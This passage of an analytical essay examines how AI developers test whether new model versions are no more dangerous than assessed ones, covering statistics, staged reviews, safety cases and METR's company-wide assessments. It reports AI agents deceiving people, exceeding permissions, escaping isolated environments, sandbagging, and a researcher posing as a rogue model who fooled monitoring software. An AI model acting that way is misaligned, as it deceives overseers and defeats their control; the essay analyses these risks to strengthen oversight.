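Two models usually do well or badly on many of the same questions, and a paired comparison removes that shared variation. This lowers the upper bound to about 6.3 points, which is much closer but still too high. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this improvement "free" because it takes no further testing.

The table shows what would happen with more tasks if the models kept solving them at the same rates.

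| Tasks | Method | Upper bound | Result with d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Separate samples | 10.1 points | Fails |
| 200 | Task by task | 6.3 | Fails |
| About 420 | Task by task | Just under 5 | Passes |
| About 1,455 | Separate samples | Just under 5 | Passes |
| 2,000 | Task by task | 3.4 | Passes |

With 2,000 tasks, the 2-point difference is statistically significant, so the new model is measurably better. The claim still passes because the improvement is smaller than the developer had decided would matter.

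The 200-task test was too small to settle whether the new version is no more capable than the old one. A new version with exactly the same ability, but whose results differed from the old one's on 14% of tasks, would fail this test about 40% of the time, so a failure on it doesn't show that the new model is dangerous.

A developer should therefore plan for more than 420 tasks. If the true gap is 2 points, the observed gap will exceed 2 points about half the time by chance, and a 420-task test will then fail. A version of Singh's formula that allows for a true gap of 2 points gives about 960 tasks for an 80% chance of passing.

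### Counting tasks correctly

The number of tasks a developer needs depends heavily on how often the two models disagree, and hardly at all on how difficult the tasks are. For a 2-point margin and no true gap between the models, Singh estimates that testing a compressed model typically takes about 2,164 questions on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 749 on GPQA, a harder science test. The compressed models disagreed with their originals on 14% of MMLU questions and about 5% of GPQA questions. A retrained version might disagree with its original more often than a compressed copy does, so a developer has to measure the rate on its own models.

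Related tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. Miller found that on one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Hacking suites can have the same problem if several tasks use the same simulated network. With a standard error three times as large, a developer would need nine times as many tasks of that kind to get the same precision, or almost 3,800 instead of 420.

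A developer with few tasks can reduce the standard error by running each one several times. In an example from Miller, going from one run per question to four halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it. The remaining third comes from which questions the test happens to contain, and repeated runs don't reduce it.

The formulas above also become unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using ordinary confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred tasks and recommends a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. The bounds for 200 tasks are therefore approximate, and those for Anthropic's 35 challenges are rough. The calculation is easy to automate with the Python library described in *evalci* (2026), which gives both a significance test and a confidence interval for paired results.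 To show that a new version is no more capable, the developer needs the upper end of the interval.

Similar total scores can also hide large changes in which questions a model gets right. Across 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found that the typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in score. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two scores were identical, the models still got different questions right.

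In the worked example, testers should examine the 16 tasks that only the new model solved. If the tasks are unrelated, chance may explain most of these successes. If 12 of them require the same way of getting past a network's defenses, the new version has probably learned a dangerous skill that the 2-point difference hides.

### Ten domains instead of one

A new version has to pass the test for every relevant risk, which is harder than passing a single test. If an acceptable version has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent domains, its chance of passing all ten is about 35% (0.9^10), so nearly two-thirds of acceptable versions would fail at least one test. Real domains are rarely independent, since a better model tends to improve at many things together, so the true chance of passing all ten would probably be between 35% and 90%.

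To have a 90% chance of passing in all ten domains, the new version needs about a 99% chance of passing in each one. If the true gap is zero and the models disagree on 14% of tasks, this raises the number of tasks needed per domain from about 480 to about 880.

Nine passes out of ten are not enough, because the failed domain could be the dangerous one. Drug regulators face the same trade-off when a drug has to work on several measures at once. According to FDA training material, requiring success on all of them makes a false claim of success rarer but also makes it easier to miss a real benefit. For dangerous capabilities, the stricter rule is better because an unnecessary full assessment takes some weeks of work, while a missed danger could do far more harm.

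The opposite problem arises if a developer can choose which results count. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates that if a drug company tests ten independent measures and needs only one to succeed, the chance of a false success rises from 2.5% to about 22%. At the 5% level used in the worked example, a developer that ran ten independent cyber benchmarks and reported only a passing result would have about a 40% chance of clearing a model that exceeded the margin on all ten.

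A capability index turns many benchmark results into a single number, which avoids multiple tests. The Frontier Model Forum gives some support for general measures, because reasoning and scientific knowledge correlate strongly with performance in specialized fields. A sudden rise in an index is therefore a good reason to order a full assessment.

The lack of a rise in an index is much weaker evidence than a rise. If a new version loses 1 point in each of nine domains and gains 14 in the tenth, its average rises by only half a point. An index works well for flagging a possible increase in capability, but it can't establish a claim about every relevant risk.

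### Five small steps

Successive versions can each pass the test and still become much more capable in total. Suppose a developer releases five updates, each truly 3 points better than the last, and compares each one with the version just before it. With d at 5 points and enough tasks, all five pass.

| Update | Excess over the previous version | Excess over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
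| 1 | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |

The fifth update exceeds the original model by three times the margin, even though each comparison was correct. If the original scored 40% and the threshold was 55%, the fifth update would have reached the threshold without the developer running a full assessment along the way.

Medical statisticians call this problem "biocreep". In Schumi and Wittes's example, drug B passes a comparison with drug A, and drug C then passes a comparison with B. If the margins are wide enough, C could be worse than a placebo. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates the problem with a chain of four treatments, the last of which is 40% less effective than the original standard of care.

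The remedy is to compare every update with the last fully assessed model, as Anthropic's old fourfold rule did. In the table, the second update would exceed that model's score by 6 points and fail, so the developer would then have to fully assess it. An update could become the new reference model only if a full assessment found its risks acceptable, not just by passing a comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, similarly proposes that researchers base the margin at least partly on the original drug's own placebo trials, not only on its result in a later comparison.

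To test both versions under the same conditions, the developer has to keep the old model and its tools usable. Storing the weights is cheap, but old software may stop working.

### When a poor test lets a stronger model pass

Careless work can help researchers get the result they hope for in a non-inferiority trial, whereas in most experiments it makes that result harder to find. Schumi and Wittes give the extreme example of a trial that accidentally mixes the two treatments in both groups. The groups would then do about equally well, and the new drug would look fine however bad it was. Even if only 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of a false pass can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*.

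Broken test software can do the same for a model. Suppose the new version is truly 8 points better, but the software crashes on 40% of tasks for both models and the developer counts crashes as failures. The expected difference shrinks to 4.8 points, which is below the margin, so with enough tasks the new version will often pass as no more capable.

A saturated benchmark, on which the best models already score close to the maximum, can't show that a new version is no more capable than the tested one. If the tested model scores 96% and the allowed margin is 5 points, every new version falls within the margin, however capable it is. The same problem arises when a benchmark is too hard. If both models fail every task, the difference in their scores is zero, but the new version may be able to complete all but the last step of each attack.

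Drug regulators ask whether a trial had "assay sensitivity", the ability to detect a real difference. Under FDA rules, a company that wants to show two drugs are similar should assess this in its report, because similar results can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. An AI developer could check its test's sensitivity by adding a third model that it already knows to be much stronger than the reference. If the test doesn't show a difference between those two, a pass for the new version is not evidence that it is no more capable. If the reference is already the developer's best model, the developer could instead use that model with a much better scaffold.

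### Equal effort for both models

A comparison is fair only if the testers draw out both models' abilities equally well. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting methods for both and comparing them at similar stages of development. But the same setup can still favor one model, since a scaffold built for the old model may suit the new one badly. A careful developer would test both models in the same setup and then spend equal time finding the best setup for each.

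The scoring must match as well. Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from a fixed set of one model's responses, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23% to 57%. A developer comparing a new score with an old published one could easily mistake the effect of a scoring change for a gain in capability, or use a scoring change to hide a real gain.

Better elicitation causes another problem, even when it helps both models equally. Suppose specialists judged the reference model safe when it solved 25% of tasks. A year later, a new scaffold lets that model solve 40%, and the new version solves 41% with the same scaffold. The new version passes the comparison, but nobody has assessed the risk of a model that solves 40%. The developer should reassess the reference model before relying on it again.

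The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. A new model that solves a task in 5% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. If an attacker can make 50 attempts and the old model almost never succeeds, comparing the two models on single attempts would badly understate the difference.

### Refusals and deliberate failure

A model can also score low because it refuses tasks it could solve. Suppose a new version can solve 50% of the tasks but refuses a fifth of them at random. It would score 40%, the same as a less capable reference model that attempts every task and solves 40%. An attacker who finds a way around the refusals could then use the new version's full ability. Testers should therefore compare versions that seldom refuse, and count refusals separately from failures.

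Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to deal with because the model may appear to be trying. Comparing the new version with the reference model may not cancel out the error, because the new version may hold back more if it is better at recognizing tests. The Frontier Model Forum did not consider sandbagging a significant risk when it wrote its report, but noted that some developers had begun looking for signs of it by checking answers against each other and examining models' reasoning.

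Further training on tasks similar to those in the test might make a model perform as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people can supply good examples, such as known software flaws, but not for skills that no human has. It is probably a worthwhile check for current models and familiar kinds of attack. The developer would have to give the new version and the tested one the same extra training for the comparison to be fair.

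### From scores to real harm

Even an accurate comparison covers only what the tasks measure. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers seldom check thoroughly whether a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to. Hacking competitions, for example, reflect only part of a real attack. If the tasks omit the skill that attackers lack, two models can score equally even though only one would help an attacker.

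New kinds of ability are especially easy to miss. A version that can interpret live video might guide a novice through laboratory work, even if it scores slightly lower than its predecessor on written biology questions. The Forum recommends that specialists consider whether such an ability changes the danger before anyone relies on the scores. Some new features, such as a longer memory for documents, may be commercially valuable without helping an attacker do anything new.

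The new version must also have the same tools, permissions and users as the reference model. An attacker may combine models, using one that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at carrying them out. Even if the new version is no more capable than the reference model, it can still supply an ability that another available model lacks.

### Equal capability, different behavior

A hacking test measures whether a model can break into a network when told to, not how often it would try unprompted. Later training can change a model's behavior without making it more capable, as it did in the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

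Minor versions may be particularly prone to changes in propensities, because developers often make them by giving an existing model more of the later training that shapes its behavior. This training can change a model's propensities a good deal while hardly changing its knowledge. A developer therefore needs to compare propensities separately, and the 5-point margin is useless for that comparison. If the old model broke out of its permitted environment in 0.01% of tasks and the new one did so in 4%, the difference would be under 5 points, but the behavior would be 400 times as common.

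Rare behavior also takes far more tests to rule out. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behavior is roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Automated tests can reach that number, but they have to resemble real use, and Anthropic found with Mythos Preview that long working sessions are difficult to imitate.

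Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any number of trials would be enough. Testers can use "honeypots", situations in which a model seems able to do harm without being noticed. A model that misbehaves in one has shown a problem, but a model that behaves well may have recognized the test. This is a strong objection to treating good results as proof of good intentions, but a weaker one to comparing versions, since the tests can still reveal that a new model behaves worse than the old one, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-6.1.

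### When a comparison is good enough

A comparison is most convincing when the new version is a smaller sibling of a fully assessed model, both have the same tools and safeguards, and the upper bound on the new version's capability gain over that model is below zero in every domain. The developer would still have to test the new version's behavior.

If a new version is about as good as the reference or slightly better, whether it needs further study depends largely on how far the reference is from a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum considers modest gains acceptable without further study when the threshold is far enough away that even a large measurement error would not bring the model near it. Close to a threshold, a small rise in a benchmark score may reflect real progress toward a dangerous ability. If the reference solves 64% of the tasks and the threshold is 70%, the reference is too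 close to the threshold for a comparison to replace expert testing, even if the new version passes with d at 5.

Lack of time is a poor reason for a weak comparison, since the Forum estimates that developers can complete mostly automated comparisons within days. Getting enough tasks is harder, because a good hacking exercise takes specialists a long time to build and a developer may have only a few dozen. With so few tasks, the comparison will often be inconclusive.

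Singh would let a developer in that position run more tasks, widen the margin and disclose the change, or report the difference without claiming that the models are equivalent. Widening the margin is too lenient for dangerous capabilities, because the developer would do so after seeing the results. Running more tasks is fine if the developer decided on the total beforehand, but adding tasks until the upper bound falls below d makes a pass by chance more likely. Otherwise, the developer should carry out a full assessment, but only in the domains where the comparison failed.

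Outsiders could check a comparison without seeing any dangerous material. For each domain, the developer would publish the margin, the date it set the margin, and four counts: the tasks that both models solved, neither solved, only the new model solved, and only the old model solved. Anyone could recalculate the upper bound from those counts if the tasks were independent and each model attempted each task once. A regulator could examine the tasks themselves in private, starting with those that only the new model solved.

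## Do reviews at earlier stages of development close the gaps?

Even a well-designed comparison comes late if the developer makes it only at release, since its staff may have used the new version for weeks by then. The developer could instead assess a model each time it is about to get more access, and decide separately whether to continue training it, whether to let employees use it for practical work, and whether to release it.

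A model can be safe enough for one stage of development but not for the next. Researchers might reasonably continue training a model that sometimes lies about its work, if it runs in an isolated environment where they can study the fault. The same model would be a poor choice as a coding assistant with access to the company's software. Another model might be safe enough for vetted employees to use but too good at hacking for public release. A developer that assesses its models only at release has in effect approved continued training and internal use without assessing the risks of either.

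### OpenAI's three stages

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it manages a model in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

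| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in an isolated environment | Signs of misbehavior as training proceeds, and how easily people can follow the model's reasoning |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | Before it begins: whether the model gets around security restrictions, and how it behaves in replays of past coding sessions |
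| External deployment | Individuals and organizations use it | Before it begins: more alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on its safeguards, and outside testing for the most capable models |

OpenAI says risk changes greatly when a model moves from research to internal use, because the model can then directly affect the systems the company runs on. To see how a new model would behave in internal use before deploying it there, OpenAI replays earlier tasks. It gives the model the record of an earlier task and lets it continue from there, while a second model imitates the responses of the software tools. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that mistakes in the imitation can reveal to the model that the task is a test.

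The tests that 日本時事新聞 lists as run before internal use mostly concern a model's behavior. They might catch an agent that ignores its permissions but would not measure how much the model could help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI partly makes up for this by giving employees' versions the same filters against biological and cyber misuse as the public version. It must also measure dangerous capabilities during development to apply its rule on safeguards for Critical models on time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less definite about timing: risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

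日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The word "may" leaves open whether the group examines every move to internal use. If it examines only the moves that somebody refers to it, the review depends on that person noticing a problem.

A review before internal deployment would also have come too late for the July incident involving Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still evaluating a research prototype. Only an earlier decision about whether to keep training and testing the model under those conditions could have prevented it.

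### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's September guidelines address that earlier decision by calling for a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The paper traces the practice to safety-critical industries, and OpenAI names aviation and nuclear power as models for it.

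Unlike a set of test results, a safety case has to connect the results to a conclusion. To argue that the next month of training will not cause severe harm, a developer might claim that the training does not reward harmful behavior, that the model can't reach outside systems, and that staff would notice an attempt to cause harm in time to stop it. Each claim needs its own evidence. If testers find a way out of the isolated environment, the second claim fails, and it is clear which part of the argument depended on it.

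OpenAI's guidelines also specify who should challenge the argument. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
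4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect.

The dissent report is a good idea because it makes criticism somebody's job. Without it, a junior researcher who doubts a flagship training run may have to volunteer an unwelcome opinion. The individual vetoes are also a stronger check than a majority vote. If each of three reviewers independently had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so the true figure would be lower.

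OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they exclude internal and external deployment, which the November account covers separately. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks that fully carrying them out would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

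A model changes throughout training, so a safety case written on the first day describes a weaker model than the one that exists on the last. Aircraft manufacturers mostly avoid this problem because the aircraft that leaves the factory should match the design in its safety case. An AI developer could state in the safety case the highest test scores for which its argument holds, then test checkpoints during the run. If a checkpoint exceeded those scores, the permission to train would expire and the developer would stop for a new review. OpenAI already tracks signs of misalignment from step to step and says it uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Developers could use hacking and biology scores in the same way.

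### Google DeepMind's rule and Anthropic's one-day review

Google DeepMind has a narrower rule. According to METR, version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework has critical capability levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. For the research levels, the framework requires a review before large internal deployments and before external ones. If a model has reached one of these levels, the company must make a safety case and an internal governance body must accept it.

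Choosing research makes sense because a model that can automate AI development may be most dangerous where AI is developed. For misuse, the company evidently sees outsiders as the main danger. That is usually right, but it overlooks dishonest employees with access to a version of the model that never refuses.

Google still makes the final decision itself. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the framework lists the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that may approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The rule also doesn't cover a model just below the research level, however widely employees use it.

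Promising early results in training were enough to prompt Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, with no threshold required. The model passed the review but then caused the incidents that Anthropic later disclosed.

The short duration was only part of the problem. A longer review with the same tests might have missed the same faults, because the tests could not easily imitate the long sessions in which the failures appeared. If a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 eight-hour sessions, testers need about 30,000 sessions without a failure to rule it out with 95% confidence. To finish in 24 hours, they would have to run 10,000 sessions at once, each in a convincing copy of the company's network.

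The review was also meant to find bad tendencies, so it could not replace measuring Mythos Preview's capabilities. Spending one day on it was still worthwhile because it could have caught a serious fault before thousands of tasks depended on the model.

### How an early result changed the plan for Astra

The best evidence that assessment during development can change a company's plans is OpenAI's August finding that GPT-6 Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. If OpenAI had found this only in a release test, all the earlier internal work would have taken place under weaker controls.

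| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI determines that Astra may be Critical and pauses internal Astra work that does not meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | It discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run and many Astra workloads are still on hold |
| August 28 | It restarts the largest run |
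| September 1 | It confirms Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability |
| September 3 | It begins releasing Astra |

The last three dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and the model's launch announcement.

The pause on Astra was partial. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some of the model's training and evaluations already met the new standard by August 18, while a significant number of workloads were waiting for better-protected environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because halting the safety tests would have delayed the evidence needed to decide what to do next.

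The evaluation only partly explains the slower pace, which OpenAI attributed to both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident. The company might have paused some training after the incident even if Astra had scored badly at hacking. The evaluation's effect is much clearer for the Astra workloads, because OpenAI paused them as soon as it reached its conclusion about the model.

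OpenAI has not published the launch date it had in mind before August 7, so outsiders can't tell how many days the assessment added. The assessment changed the conditions of the work and probably its schedule, but the model still reached customers within a month, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. That may have been the right outcome, but one would also expect it from a company that treats an alarming result as a list of problems to fix before launch.

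Testing Astra before release was better than waiting until release, but OpenAI could have tested it even earlier. By the time of the test, Astra was already capable enough to cause alarm, and some employees had probably been using it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company responded by introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

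### Unfinished models and repeated delays

Early test results are much better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A checkpoint that breaks into a well-defended network has that ability, and more training will rarely remove it. But if the checkpoint fails, the finished model may still succeed a month later. Astra's August result was useful because it was bad; a good result at that point would have supported a few more weeks of training, but not a release.

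Behavior is even harder to judge early, because the training meant to make the model honest and obedient may be unfinished. Tests can also exaggerate the danger. OpenAI found that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests can still help a developer compare checkpoints.

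Three full assessments of every model would take a lot of staff time, about 960 person-days at a rough 320 each. A 20-day assessment before internal use would also keep the model from staff for about four weeks. It would be better to do most of the slow capability testing before wide internal use, then repeat before release only the parts whose results could have changed with further training or new safeguards. This adds less work than it seems to, since the developer has to do the testing before release anyway. The developer mainly loses the early weeks of internal use, which are very valuable to it if the model speeds up its research.

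Pauses are more disruptive. According to Help Net Security, meeting OpenAI's stricter security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. A month later, the company had to stop training and evaluating its most capable models again, from September 20 to October 1, this time because an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot.

A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by OpenAI's leaders, describes a proposal for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed thresholds. Shared rules would put a company that stops at less of a disadvantage. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to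 show to pass it.

### Who can say no?

Everyone with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines is an executive of the company, which wants the training run to succeed. To counter this, the guidelines reportedly hold the leader of a run accountable for its safety case in performance reviews and give the Safety and Security Committee access to the safety case. How well this works depends on how the company treats the first executive to stop an important run. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the claim.

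Outside organizations have begun to examine models at earlier stages of development. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments cover models during training and internal use. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, ITPro reports. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers.

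Embedding assessors at OpenAI is a large improvement on giving them a few days with a nearly finished model. They can study training data and checkpoints and talk to the researchers who made them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that their access still falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavorable. The assessors investigate and report, which can embarrass OpenAI into stopping a run, but only its executives can veto one.

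### When does internal deployment begin?

How strict a review before internal deployment is depends on what counts as internal deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts a system as deployed when the developer releases it to certain users or applies it to certain real-world tasks. Under that definition, a checkpoint is deployed once a single engineer uses it to fix the company's software. Google DeepMind's rule applies only to large internal deployments.

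OpenAI requires its internal deployment review when a model leaves the isolated research environment. That line is easier to check than the number of users and more closely related to the danger, because a few people can run a great many agents. But researchers also use models within that environment, as well as training and testing them. In OpenAI's own example, researchers combined 10,000 agents to attempt the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Work on that scale could take place without the review, as long as the agents stayed in isolation.

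A developer that wanted to avoid the review could therefore keep more and more of its valuable work in the research stage. This would do little harm if the isolation held, but OpenAI's models got through it in July and again in September. That is a good reason to require a review of very large projects inside the research environment too.

### Updates after the review

Developers usually keep improving a model after staff start using it. If they replaced the internal version every week over a period as long as Mythos Preview's 42 days, employees would use about six versions before the announcement. The developer could review each version for a day but not for 20 business days, so it again has to decide which updates are small enough to go without review, with even less outside scrutiny than at release.

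As with minor versions, the remedy is to compare each internal update with the last version that passed a full review, and never only with last week's. Frequent replacement can also weaken the evidence from internal use. OpenAI says that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and a version that staff use for seven days may be replaced before its rarest faults appear.

New permissions can also make a review out of date. An agent that passed when it could only suggest code becomes more dangerous when an administrator lets it change the company's servers. The approval should list the version, tools and permissions it covers, and expire when any of them changes materially.

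## Do periodic assessments of a whole company close the gaps?

A developer that replaces its internal model every week will always be running versions that nobody has fully reviewed. One solution is to assess everything the company is running on a set date, whether or not it is planning a launch: its public and unreleased models, their permissions and the software that monitors them. Illinois's annual audits and the EU's six-month updates also follow a fixed schedule, though each EU update covers only one model.

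Assessing a whole company can reveal risks that depend on how the company uses a model. Suppose a coding agent gets around a restriction once in 10,000 tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, this happens about once every ten days. If the company expands to a million tasks a day, it happens about 100 times a day, but this doesn't trigger a new release test because the model is the same. The possible harm also depends on which passwords the agent can reach and whether anyone would notice that it had got around the restriction.

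METR decided to try this approach in late 2025. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) sets out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI "for each company as an entity" and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The idea came from METR's work on GPT-5, when it had tried to cover OpenAI's near-future models as well as GPT-5 itself.

### METR's pilot at four companies

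Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first exercise, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR published the results on May 19 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without any person's knowledge or permission. It also assesses how well such a deployment could survive the company's security measures.

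The exercise had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works).
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR tested the shared models and some public ones, and combined the results with the companies' information, system cards and other research.
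4. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, but METR sent it as a notice and did not ask for their approval.

METR organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report March - June 2026* gives the main findings. To study means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

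To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, from the companies and from its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or to make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The evidence on opportunity included an experiment in which a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. However, the monitors can normally read a model's reasoning, and they couldn't read the researcher's notes. METR thinks that with access to those notes, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

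METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The monitoring experiment is the best argument for assessing a whole company. It found weaknesses in Anthropic's software that a test of any single model could easily have missed, and that would have mattered whichever model staff were using. METR also believes the breadth of the exercise let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed. METR is judging its own project, but the claim is plausible because its GPT-5 work had relied heavily on assurances from OpenAI.

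The exercise covered only one kind of danger. It could not show whether a customer could use one of the companies' public models to make a pathogen.

### What the companies could hold back

The companies joined the pilot voluntarily, and METR openly describes the concessions it made in return. Any company could leave at any point before approving non-public information for the report, and METR would not reveal that it had left. A company with an embarrassing result would have had the most reason to leave. Outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

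Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls this judgment subjective. It reports that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the cases it noted.

METR depends on good relations with the companies and admits that this affected its decisions. It challenged redactions only when it had relatively strong grounds. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A regulator therefore could not learn from the public report which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

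METR stands by its conclusions. The terms were also better than in some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit evaluation reports for a company's approval. No participant could block this report. But companies can leave the process in secret, so it works best for those with little to hide.

### The second exercise

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. In the exercise it lists for August to October, it instead studied only Anthropic and how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

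METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of a general capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

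Some of the most useful data came from models that had not been released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in a recent system card, to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, and a series of release tests would have supported that mistake.

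The finding also affects how often assessors should assess a company. If the pace of progress has doubled, six months now bring about as much progress as a year did before, so a schedule that seemed cautious in 2025 may be too slow.

| | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment and keep it going? | How much is AI speeding up the company's AI research? |
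| Evidence from inside | The most capable internal models, and information on their use and monitoring | Internal benchmark scores, computing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews |
| Redactions | None important to the conclusions, except where METR noted them | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Time from the end of the work to publication | 64 days | 7 days |

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from the public version. METR could state its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted and explain whether a finding depended on it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster,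 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

McCandlish's reason is a good one, but it coincides with the company's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell which one the company is acting on. Giving the full version to a government body would help. Thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it.

METR has completed two exercises, but it asked different questions in each, so nobody can compare the results to see whether a company is getting safer. To make that comparison possible, METR would have to repeat at least part of the first exercise.

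### Anthropic assesses itself

Anthropic's Risk Reports also assess a whole company, but Anthropic writes them itself. They come out every three to six months and cover its models as a group, including internal ones. If a significantly more capable model comes out between reports, Anthropic analyzes it separately.

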